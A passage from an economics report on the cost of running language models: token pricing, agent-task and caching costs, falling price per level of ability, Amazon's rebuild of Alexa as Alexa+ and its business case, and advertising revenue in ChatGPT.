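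A larger model has more parameters to load and more calculations to make. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) cites 2024 prices of 20 cents per million tokens for the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 90 cents for the version with 70 billion. The larger version had almost nine times as many parameters and cost 4.5 times as much.

A model's total size has since become a poorer guide to its price. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters, yet Willison (2026) lists it at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. A "mixture of experts" design can make large models cheap by using only part of the model for each token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that such models made up much of the best-value group among mid-priced and expensive open-weight models. They caution that these models also tend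 to be newer, so other improvements may explain some of the advantage.

### One chatbot answer

Developers who use a model through its programming interface pay separately for the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes:

**cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. Suppose the model reads 1,500 tokens, made up of a question, some earlier conversation and standing instructions, and writes 500 tokens, or about 375 words. The answer costs

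1,500 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 500 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.012 + $0.020 = $0.032.

If the model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before it answers, the cost rises to $0.112. The table repeats the calculation for other models, using Anthropic's list prices for Opus and Sonnet. The price for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, comes from *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article on the price cuts that followed.

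| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Answer without reasoning | Answer with 2,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | $0.075 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.032 | $0.112 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.016 | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.008 | $0.028 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.27 | $0.0003 | $0.0009 |

An answer from DeepSeek V4 Flash costs less than either estimate for an Alexa command, even with reasoning. An answer from Fable 5.2 with reasoning costs at least 25 times as much as the command. A chatbot can therefore cost less to run than a voice assistant, but its cost depends mostly on which model the provider uses and how long it lets the model reason. Reasoning can also cancel out years of price cuts. Without reasoning, the Fable 5.2 answer costs less than half as much as GPT-4's, but with reasoning it costs about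 50% more.

### List price and the provider's own cost

These are the prices customers pay, and the provider's cost should normally be lower. The gap is small for open-weight models, because any company can host them and undercut a rival that charges too much. *Inference economics of language models* compared 2024 prices for Llama 3 with the cost of renting chips at $2 per chip per hour, and estimated that providers charged less than twice the rental cost.

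Outsiders can't make this check for a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, because only the developer and its partners sell it. OpenAI's compute margin on paying users was reportedly about 70% in October 2025, which implies that it spent about 30 cents on inference for every dollar they paid. At the same margin, the $0.032 answer from Fable 5.2 would cost Anthropic about one cent, though its margin on that model could be quite different.

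Another estimate comes from OpenAI's total inference bill, which Sacra puts at $8.4 billion for 2025. ChatGPT's consumer plans were handling about 2.6 billion messages a day in June of that year. At that rate for the whole year, the bill comes to about 0.9 cents a message. The true average was probably lower, because the bill also covers businesses and developers. The average also combines very different requests, so it can't show what a long answer from OpenAI's best model cost.

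Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists batch processing, in which customers accept a delay, at half price. Anthropic can presumably run this work when its chips would otherwise be idle, so it costs less to serve than a request from someone waiting for a reply.

### An agent's task of 50 steps

In the earlier example of an agent's task, 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each required the model to read 2.55 million tokens. Suppose the model writes 500 of each step's tokens, or 25,000 in all, and the other 1,500 are results from its tools, such as the contents of a file.

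At the list prices for Fable 5.2, the input costs $20.40 and the output $1.00, so the task costs $21.40. Input accounts for over 95% of the total, and nearly all of that is for text the model has already processed.

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input, because the model processes the history more times and the history is longer on average. With 100 steps, the input would total 10.1 million tokens.

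Caching removes most of this cost. A model calculates intermediate results for every token it reads. The provider can store those results and load them at the next step, so the model processes only the new text. This works as long as the earlier text is unchanged and the next step comes before the stored results expire. Anthropic sells storage for five minutes or an hour. Input to Claude Opus 5 normally costs $5 per million tokens. Reading a million tokens and storing the results for five minutes costs $6.25, and each reuse costs $0.50. Caching therefore saves money the first time the model rereads the text, because two readings cost $6.75 instead of $10.

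Fable 5.2 has an even larger discount, with a price of $0.20 per million for reused tokens, one fortieth of the normal input price. If storing text for five minutes costs 25% extra, as it does for other Claude models, the 50-step task now costs:

| Part of the task | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, read and stored | 100,000 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Old text, reused from the cache | 2,450,000 | $0.20 | $0.49 |
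| Text the model writes | 25,000 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | | | $2.49 |

Caching cuts the bill by 88%. Input still makes up 60% of it, in line with what Bai and colleagues found. The cost also rises more slowly with the length of the task:

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $1.08 | $0.42 |
| 50 | 2.55 million | $21.40 | $2.49 |
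| 200 | 40.2 million | $325.60 | $15.96 |

Caching greatly reduces the cost of rereading, but that cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. In this example, it overtakes all the other costs at about 200 steps. Caching makes long tasks affordable, but they still aren't cheap, because agents that work for days take far more steps than that.

The cost of a task also depends on the agent software that runs the model. Amazon (2026) reports that its agent software cuts this cost by 32% compared with other agent software running the same models, because it uses tokens more efficiently. Amazon sells the cloud services that this software runs on, so it has a reason to present the comparison favorably. But the result is plausible, since the software controls how much history is sent back to the model at each step.

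### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of a given level of model performance has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI tracked how much developers had to pay per token for a model that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of that year's work. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls came in the last year of the data and might not continue.

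A price per token can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes four times as many, the answer costs twice as much. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the price of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by the cheapest price at the time. They then fitted this equation to models that offered the best value when they appeared:

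log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + g × time

Here g is the yearly change in price for models with the same score, with scores converted to a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. Prices fell an estimated 5- to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. The evidence is strongest for the science questions, with 138 prices for 93 models, and weakest for software engineering, with 21 prices for 19 models. When models that offered poor value are included, prices fell about half as fast.

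Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. Competition can lower the price of a closed model without making it cheaper to run, so they looked at open-weight models, which should sell close to cost. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell about 3-fold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Such improvements lower the provider's cost as well as the customer's price.

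Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an Epoch AI comparison on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low-effort setting got the same score with 5 million tokens, 88% fewer.

Token prices have fallen more slowly when measured over longer periods. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that they fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little under 3-fold per year on average. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier.

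### Customers move to better models

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models by changing one piece of text in their code. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the price per token fell 71% per year after they adjusted for ability, speed and other features, but the average price customers paid fell only 17% per year.

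The gap arises because prices fall mainly when new models arrive. The list prices of existing models changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, and when the price of a heavily used model did change, it was as likely to go up as down. Customers therefore have to switch models to benefit, and many switch to a better model instead of a cheaper one.

| Measure | What stays the same | Change per year |
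|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | Benchmark score | Falls 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a whole benchmark | Benchmark score | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues, price per token | Ability, speed and other features | Falls 3.4-fold (71%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price paid per token | Nothing | Falls 17% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of running a benchmark on the leading models | Position among the best models | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

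The last row is most directly relevant to companies that sell the best models. Each year's leading models were larger and reasoned for longer, so they cost more to run, even as the abilities of earlier models became cheap.

A provider can't easily avoid this by continuing to sell an old model as it gets cheaper to run. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. Because OpenRouter was growing quickly, the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less in dollars than before. But they estimate that the fall would have been 67% to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue.

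A leading model's share of use halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, but did not decline for translation. Older models may already translate well enough that customers gain little by switching. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and large companies that have tested a model thoroughly probably switch more slowly. Even so, these results suggest that providers can save money on simple, settled uses but must keep offering expensive new models to programmers.

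### Cost per task on current models

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a cost per task that reflects both prices and token use. When it introduced the measure in June 2026, it divided the total cost of running the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks, but it now publishes a weighted average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the current index combines nine benchmarks, including long agent tasks in software engineering, business and scientific research. Its cost per task is therefore much higher than the cost of answering an ordinary chatbot question.

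The figures below come from *Anthropic* and *Meta*, Artificial Analysis' pages on the two companies' models. "Low" and "max" are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons and works on each task.

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (low) | 54 | $3.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 49 | $12.99 |
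| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (low) | 19 | $0.04 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 7 | $0.53 |

Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 within about three months. On its lowest setting, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Fable 5.1 did on its highest, for less than a quarter of the cost. On its highest setting, it costs twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic cut the prices of input, output and reused tokens by a fifth. If the mix of tokens stayed about the same, Fable 5.2 must use about 2.5 times as many tokens per task on that setting.

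The last few points of ability also cost the most. Meta's Muse Wonder scores eight points more than its Muse Ember and costs about 50 times as much per task. A company that can serve most requests with a model like Ember, and send only the hardest to one like Wonder, would save a lot of money.

### Growth in tokens per task

Several other releases in 2026 followed the same pattern. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on its highest setting, 20% more than Fable 5, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Anthropic had cut the price of reused tokens by 75%, which saved about $1.40 per task, but the extra output added more than that. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more tokens per task than the previous version and took about three times as many turns in agent tasks, which means more rereading.

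Higher token prices can have the same effect. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at twice the token price of Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reports that running the full index cost $9,940 instead of $4,970. Both the price and the total cost doubled, so token use can't have been the main cause. A model can also use fewer tokens and still cost more. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 used about half as many tokens as Google's Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version of the index, but cost $1,498 to test, compared with $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro.

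Competition can bring the price of a new ability down within months. About three months after its launch, Fable 5 scored 62 on the September index at $3.14 per task. By then, Artificial Analysis had measured Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 61 for $0.55 per task, less than a fifth of the cost.

Costs from different versions of the index can't show a trend, because the tests have become longer and harder. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task in September and costs $12.99 on the current index, at the same effort setting. Customers' bills rise in a similar way when they give agents more ambitious work, even if the model and its price stay the same.

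### Why Amazon's figures don't give a price

Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Amazon reported in October 2026 that Bedrock's total token volume had grown nearly 17-fold in a year and that Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, were spending nearly seven times as much on it. These figures don't show how much the price per token changed, because the token figure covers all customers and the spending figure covers only the Fortune 500.

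An invented example shows how wrong the division can be. Suppose every token costs the same in both years. Large companies increase their use from 10 units to 70, and all other customers increase theirs from 10 to 270. Total volume rises 17-fold, from 20 units to 340, and large companies' spending rises 7-fold, although the price per token has not changed.

Even matching figures would give only the average price paid. That average falls when customers choose cheaper models or agents reuse more cached text, even if no model has become cheaper. Amazon's figures do show that token use is growing extremely fast. Token use on OpenRouter also grew, from 12 billion a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Both totals include new customers, so they don't measure how many tokens each task uses.

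### Has a typical task become cheaper?

Doing the same task equally well costs far less than it did two years ago. A request for a recipe or a translation doesn't require a more capable model than it did then, so the provider can answer it with a cheap one. The cost of answering such requests has almost certainly fallen, unless the provider chooses a model that reasons at length. Most messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans are everyday requests like these, so falling prices should make its free users cheaper to serve.

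Developers and businesses that use agents probably pay more for a typical task than they used to, because they now assign longer tasks and use better models. At Fable 5.2's list prices, the 50-step task costs 78 times as much as the chatbot answer without reasoning, even with caching. If the price of a given level of ability kept falling 5- to 10-fold per year, the agent task would fall to the chatbot answer's current cost in two to three years. By then, customers may well be giving agents tasks with hundreds of steps.

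## A before-and-after case: Alexa rebuilt on language models

Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether language models change the economics of a voice assistant. Amazon kept the same speakers in the same homes and still hoped Alexa users would spend money elsewhere at Amazon. The new Alexa should earn more if the old one lost money because it could do too little. But if the problem was that people won't pay for the kind of help a speaker gives, the new one could lose more, since people who use it more cost more to serve.

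### Two years of delays

Amazon first demonstrated an Alexa built on a language model in September 2023 and said American owners would soon get a free preview. *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) draws on interviews with more than a dozen former employees, one of whom said the model had not met Amazon's own criteria for release. Reuters reported in June 2024 that Amazon called the new assistant "Remarkable Alexa" internally.

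The old Alexa made the rebuild harder. It ran on small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules. Its users had learned to speak in short commands, so Amazon had few real conversations to train on and had to generate artificial ones. A former researcher told Goldman that the new model had trained on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.

Alexa's losses may also have slowed the work. Former employees said Amazon prioritized AI products for its profitable cloud business, while the Alexa team lacked the newest chips. Amazon denied that Alexa had lost priority, said it had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and called the former employees' information dated. People who leave a troubled project may judge it harshly, but their account is plausible because a company has less reason to give scarce computing power to a product that loses billions.

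*Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024) describes internal documents from August to November 2024. Amazon missed at least three dates it had set that year for announcing the new Alexa, the last of them November 14. Testers gave the assistant a satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5.

Slow replies were a critical problem. The old Alexa could match "turn on the light" to a function almost instantly, but a language model has to read the request along with its instructions, choose a tool and write the command token by token before the light comes on. A larger model may make fewer mistakes, but it usually takes longer and costs more, so Amazon could not fix everything by switching to one.

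Staff also doubted that people would pay. Roth, summarizing the Wall Street Journal's reporting from July 2024, wrote that the rumored price was up to $10 a month and that employees were unsure the new version would catch on. One reason, according to Del Rey's documents, was that the new Alexa would start with just over 300 skills, while the old one had about 100,000. Employees saw a "high risk" that customers would resent paying for fewer features.

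The documents also suggest the market for a subscription was small. About 3.8 million people, nearly 10% of those who actively used Alexa through an Echo, had devices too old for the new version. That implies roughly 40 million active Echo users, perhaps counting only the United States, where Amazon planned to start. At $10 a month, 35 million of them would have had to subscribe to cover the $4.2 billion of fixed costs Amazon had projected for 2021.

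### From $20 a month to free with Prime

Amazon avoided these doubts by not asking most customers to pay for Alexa+. Fortune (2025) reported a price of $20 a month at the announcement, with no charge for Prime members. Prime then cost $14.99 a month in the United States, so few people had a reason to buy Alexa+ alone, and the $20 price mainly made Prime look like a bargain.

Amazon released Alexa+ gradually, first through a free, invitation-only program called Early Access. The assistant went from 100,000 users in May 2025 to more than a million in June (Çelebi, 2025), and Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Prime members get unlimited use for the whole household, and people without Prime can pay $19.99 a month or use a limited text chat for free (Amazon, 2026). PPC Land describes the assistant as a core membership benefit alongside streaming and fast delivery.

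By the end of October 2026, Alexa+ had reached 13 countries, most recently Japan (Amazon, 2026). Only the United States and Canada had moved beyond Early Access. In the other 11, eligible customers still got Alexa+ free with or without Prime, so it brought in no subscription revenue there.

### What bundling does to the profit formula

When someone who already has Prime starts using Alexa+, Amazon receives no extra fee, but it pays for every request. The assistant can earn its cost back only indirectly:

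**contribution per member = p × V + s − q × c**

Here p is how much Alexa+ raises the chance that the person joins or keeps Prime, V is Amazon's yearly profit from a member, and s is any extra profit from shopping and advertising. As before, q is the number of requests a year and c is the cost of each.

The prices in the previous section allow a rough estimate of c. The estimate assumes that each request sends the model 5,000 tokens, including its instructions, a list of the household's devices and some earlier conversation, and that the model replies with 50. The model then costs about $0.0007 per request at DeepSeek V4 Flash's prices and $0.0105 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Speech recognition and a synthetic voice add about $0.0006. The table assumes four requests a day, roughly twice the average in the Google Assistant logs, and an invented profit of $100 a year per Prime member.

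| | Cheap model | Mid-priced model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per request (c) | $0.0013 | $0.011 |
| Cost per user per year (1,460 requests) | About $2 | About $16 |
| Extra Prime members needed per 100 users | 2 | 16 |

An old Alexa command cost between $0.0014 and $0.0044 by the same kind of estimate, so the new technology doesn't have to cost more per request. The choice of model affects the cost most. Alexa+ runs on Amazon's own Nova models and on Anthropic's, and Amazon can save money by sending simple commands to the cheapest model that handles them well. Reusing stored input would also lower the figures in the second column.

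Keeping two extra members per 100 users seems achievable, but keeping 16 seems unlikely, because many Alexa users would keep Prime for the deliveries anyway. Unlimited use adds to the risk, as with any flat fee, and members were often already paying this one before the assistant existed.

### How many people use it, and how much

Amazon's user figures have grown quickly, partly because they now seem to cover more products. In February 2026, Amazon said tens of millions of people had joined Early Access. In October, Amazon (2026) said "hundreds of millions" were using "the new Alexa experiences".

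In between, Amazon had combined Alexa+ with Rufus, the shopping chatbot in its app and website, to make Alexa for Shopping (PYMNTS, *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*, 2026). Rufus already had more than 300 million users in 2025. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used the combined product over 12 months and that interactions grew 570% in a year. Someone who had never owned an Echo would count as a user after typing one question into the Amazon app. If the "hundreds of millions" include these shoppers, as seems likely, the figure is a poor measure of how many households talk to Alexa+.

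The figures on use per person are closer to a before-and-after comparison. Amazon says customers talk to the new Alexa two to three times as much as they did to the old one. In Canada, Amazon (2025) reports that use doubled, smart-home use rose by 60% and requests for recipes rose fivefold. Since smart-home use grew more slowly than total use, its share must have fallen by about a fifth. So people seem to be using Alexa+ for a wider range of things, which rarely happened with the old Alexa after the first few hours.

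Some of the increase may be temporary or misleading. People who asked for early access were probably keen users, and people often experiment with new products. A conversation also takes several turns, so "find me a recipe" followed by two clarifying questions may count as three interactions where the old Alexa would have recorded one. And a recipe earns Amazon nothing unless the person buys the ingredients there.

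Japan could provide a cleaner comparison. Customers there used Alexa nearly 30 billion times in the three years before Alexa+ arrived, or about 10 billion times a year. In the last year of that period, they controlled smart-home devices 2.6 billion times and asked 410 million questions. If total use that year was close to the average, smart-home commands made up about 26% of it, almost the same share as in the Google Assistant logs, and questions made up about 4%. Figures for the same households after a year with Alexa+ would show how much their habits had changed.

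### Does the assistant make people spend more?

In July 2026, Amazon's Andy Jassy said American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend over 40% more per order than those who don't. By October the figure was 50%. As with Echo owners' higher spending, this doesn't show that the product caused the difference.

In this invented example, a 40% gap appears even though the assistant has no effect. Of 100 customers, half tend to buy expensive things, such as televisions, and half mostly buy staples. The first group has more reason to ask for advice.

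| | Average order | Customers who use the assistant | Customers who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of expensive things | $80 | 20 | 30 |
| Buyers of staples | $30 | 5 | 45 |
| Average order in each column | – | $70 | $50 |

Users could spend $70 per order and non-users $50 even if every customer would have spent the same without the assistant. Amazon's figure also measures the size of an order, not spending over a year. A customer who combines two small orders into one large one increases their average order size without spending more over the year.

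An earlier claim has the same weakness. *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025) reports that customers who used Rufus while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. But someone who asks whether a coat is warm enough for winter is probably closer to buying one than someone who is only browsing, so Rufus may not have caused the difference.

A randomized trial could settle the matter. Amazon would pick customers at random, hide the assistant from half of them for a year, and compare the two groups' total spending per person, after returns. It would have to include people who had access to the assistant but didn't use it, because counting only users would bring back the original problem. Suppose people with access spend $1,006 on average and people without it spend $1,000. If a fifth of those with access use the assistant, it raises spending by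 $30 per user ($6 / 0.2), or about 3%.

The same method would work for Alexa+ on speakers. Amazon sent out invitations gradually, so it could have chosen the first recipients at random and compared their spending and Prime cancellations with those of people still waiting. It may have run such trials, but it has not published any.

### Downstream impact again

Amazon publishes an estimate of the extra sales from its chatbot Rufus, based on downstream impact, the internal measure that once helped justify Alexa's losses. Smith reports that Amazon tracks purchases for seven days after a customer uses Rufus, and that Jassy expected the chatbot to add more than $10 billion of sales a year. Amazon later put the figure for 2025 at nearly $12 billion. According to PPC Land, this is meant to include only purchases that customers might not have made without Rufus, and the calculation depends on assumptions.

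The estimate is in one respect more believable than a similar one for the Echo would be, because Rufus answers questions about products, while most Echo commands have nothing to do with shopping. But Rufus users have already opened Amazon's store, and the seven-day window makes it easy to credit Rufus with purchases they would have made that week anyway.

Even if the whole $12 billion is real, a 7% margin would yield a profit of only $840 million, or $2.80 for each of Rufus's 300 million users. According to Smith, internal documents obtained by Business Insider projected a similar profit of more than $700 million for 2025, rising to $1.2 billion by 2027, including advertising. The 2027 projection equals about a quarter of the devices business's average yearly loss between 2017 and 2021.

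Putting Rufus under the Alexa name may also make the rebuilt Alexa look better than it is. Rufus was already producing these sales in the app before the merger. If Amazon now credits them to Alexa, Alexa's results improve even if nobody buys more through an Echo.

Advertising is another possible source of revenue. In early 2026, Amazon introduced sponsored prompts in Rufus, which suggest questions about an advertiser's product. According to Amazon (2026), nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue the conversation about the advertiser's brand, but that figure excludes shoppers who ignore the prompts. EMARKETER's *A leaked Amazon pitch deck makes the case for Rufus ads* reports that advertisers wouldn't pay for the ads until the open test phase ended.

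Amazon's total advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, half the rate of a year earlier. That isn't good evidence that the assistant is failing to sell ads. Prime Day took place in the third quarter in 2025 but mostly in the second quarter in 2026, which would have lowered the growth rate regardless of the assistant. Jassy expected growth to return to the high teens by the end of the year.

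Amazon has not disclosed a profit or loss for Alexa+. Its accounts still don't report Alexa separately, and its announcements of Alexa+ users and features omit revenue and costs. The best indication is an interview from around the launch of Amazon's late-2025 devices, which MEXC reposted. Panos Panay, who runs the devices business, said the business was still losing money overall, although some products had become profitable and others were moving toward profitability.

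### The end of a privacy option

Some Echo owners also lost a privacy setting in the rebuild. "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" let certain Echo models turn speech into text on the device, so Amazon received the text but not the audio. Amazon ended the setting on March 28, 2025, shortly after announcing Alexa+. It told users of the setting by email that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud.

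Owners can still tell Amazon not to keep their recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio after processing the request, but the smart speaker can no longer recognize who is talking. This protects owners less than before, because they have to trust Amazon to delete recordings that previously never left the house. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle American regulators' charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long.

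The need for more computing explains only part of the change. A language model in the cloud can work from text, which the old setting already supplied. Audio lets Alexa+ tell family members apart and respond to tone of voice. Supporting one system is also cheaper than supporting two. The setting worked only in English and on a few device models, so Amazon probably gave up little by ending it. But the change applied to everyone who used the setting, whether or not they wanted Alexa+.

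### Siri and Google Assistant

Apple and Google have rebuilt their assistants too. In January 2026, they announced a multi-year deal to base Apple's models, including those behind a new Siri, on Google's Gemini. They did not publish the price, but Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. That is less than 50 cents a year for each of Apple's more than two billion active devices, though running the model may cost extra. Google pays Apple far more to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. In 2022, it paid about $20 billion, according to court documents.

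Apple can afford this because it still earns its money when it sells the device. An October 2026 headline on Fortune's *Amazon Alexa* news page called Apple's new home devices a bet on the upgraded Siri.

Google doesn't need to license a model because it owns Gemini, but it does pay for distribution. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company pays Samsung a fixed monthly amount for each device that comes with Gemini, plus a share of advertising revenue. Google had planned to replace Assistant with Gemini on most phones during 2025, then extended the work into 2026, so Amazon was not alone in finding the change difficult. On home speakers, Google made basic use of Gemini free but required a subscription for longer conversations, starting at $10 a month. That subscription is a more direct test than Alexa+ of whether people will pay for a better assistant at home, but Google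 hasn't said how many subscribe.

### What a single case can show

Alexa+ shows that a language model can get people to use the same speakers more and for more purposes. Amazon hasn't yet published results that show whether this makes an assistant profitable.

Even a published profit would be hard to interpret, because Amazon also cut staff, merged Alexa with a shopping chatbot and raised the price of its speakers at the same time. The new Echo Dot costs $99.99, twice the usual price of the small Echo in 2017 and almost exactly what Techsponential thought Amazon should have charged. If the devices business starts to make money, higher speaker prices might be as much of the reason as the language model.

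A continued loss would be easier to interpret. If Alexa+ still lost billions of dollars a year after a full release, even though people used it twice as much as the old Alexa, then the old Alexa's limited abilities could not have been the only cause of its losses. That result would count against free or bundled assistants more than against ChatGPT or Claude, which many people pay for directly. To learn whether people would pay directly for Alexa+, Amazon would have to sell it separately for less than Prime.

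## Market trials: advertising, shopping commissions and subscriptions in chatbots

Amazon gives Alexa+ away with Prime, so we can learn little from the Alexa+ launch about what an assistant can earn by itself. ChatGPT is a better test because OpenAI has tried advertising, shopping commissions and subscriptions on the same product. Most of the evidence comes from product launches, which have no comparison group. A few randomized experiments isolate causes better, but they are small or artificial.

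### Advertising in ChatGPT

Smart speaker ads make listeners wait, and Amazon restricted them because they annoyed people. ChatGPT has shown ads since February 2026, but users can skip past them on the screen. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that the ads are always labeled, are separate from the answer and don't influence it. OpenAI matches each ad to the current conversation. In some countries, and depending on the user's settings, it also uses their wider ChatGPT activity.

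Ad revenue grew quickly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first trial reached an annual run rate of $100 million in under two months. In May, OpenAI released a tool that lets businesses buy ads without a salesperson, which Axios notes is most useful to companies too small to hire a big agency. By the end of August, the run rate was $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, the run rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a big online shopping day on November 30.

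This is still very little per user. The table compares it with Google's and Meta's 2025 advertising revenue per person in the world, using a population of about 8.2 billion. The revenue figures for both companies come from Investing.com's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026* (2026). Their revenue per user must be higher than the table shows, because not everyone uses their products.

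| | Ad revenue per year | Users | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August 2026 | $1 billion (run rate) | 1 billion a week | $1.00 |
| ChatGPT, before the holidays | $2 billion (run rate) | 1.2 billion a week | $1.67 |
| ChatGPT, after Cyber Monday | $3 billion (run rate) | 1.2 billion a week | $2.50 |
| Meta, 2025 | $196 billion | At most 8.2 billion | At least $24 |
| Google, 2025 | $295 billion | At most 8.2 billion | At least $36 |
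| OpenAI's target for 2030 | $100 billion | 2.75 billion a week | $36 |

The ChatGPT figures are somewhat too low for people who see ads, because the calculation includes subscribers and people in countries without ads. But the $3 billion may be a holiday peak.

Even at the Cyber Monday pace, ads would not have covered the roughly $3.9 billion that OpenAI appears to have spent on computing for free users in 2025, when it had fewer of them. Whether ads can cover computing costs depends largely on the model. At the mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT users sent an average of about 1,340 messages a year. That many short answers would cost just under 50 cents at DeepSeek V4 Flash's list prices, but almost $11 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Revenue of $2.50 per user would easily cover the cost with DeepSeek, but less than a quarter of the cost with Claude.

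### How far ad revenue could grow

OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. If the run rate rose steadily between the reported figures and stays at $3 billion through December, ads will bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026.

The 2030 target requires about 15 times as much revenue per user as the Cyber Monday pace. Most ChatGPT campaigns now use either cost-per-click pricing, in which the advertiser pays only when someone clicks, or bidding that aims for a result such as a sale. If, for illustration, a click costs $1, then $2.50 a year means that each user clicks on an ad about once every 540 messages. Reaching $36 at the same price and level of use would require a click every 37 messages. OpenAI could also reach $36 if people sent more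 messages or advertisers paid more per click.

That is ambitious, but Google already earns at least as much per user. People often ask ChatGPT about things they might buy, such as business software or a home renovation, and describe their needs in more detail than they would in a search box. Advertisers should be willing to pay more to reach someone who has just explained what they want.

The speed of the launch is weaker evidence. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, concludes that OpenAI is not simply repeating the rise of Google and Facebook, though it clearly hopes to. One difference is that OpenAI already had about 900 million weekly users when it began selling ads, so it could reach $1 billion in ad revenue while earning very little from each user.

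### Early results without a comparison group

To show that the ads work, OpenAI cites an online shop that made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on them over 28 days. The shop may still have lost money on the ads. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, $100 of ads brings in $300 of sales, of which it keeps $90, so it loses $10. It loses more if some of the customers would have bought anyway. OpenAI also chose the example, so it may not be typical.

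MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several advertising agencies had complained of poor results days before OpenAI's announcement. AdExchanger found that many clients saw "value in being early" but wanted better ways to measure results before spending more. So some of the current spending is experimental, and advertisers could withdraw it if results disappoint. OpenAI also gave many advertisers free credits, but told AdExchanger that the $1 billion does not include them.

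OpenAI says that ads have not reduced users' trust. It told Semafor that people click away from ads at a "far lower" rate than when testing began. The ads may have become more relevant, but people may also have learned to ignore them, or those who disliked ads most may have left or bought a subscription.

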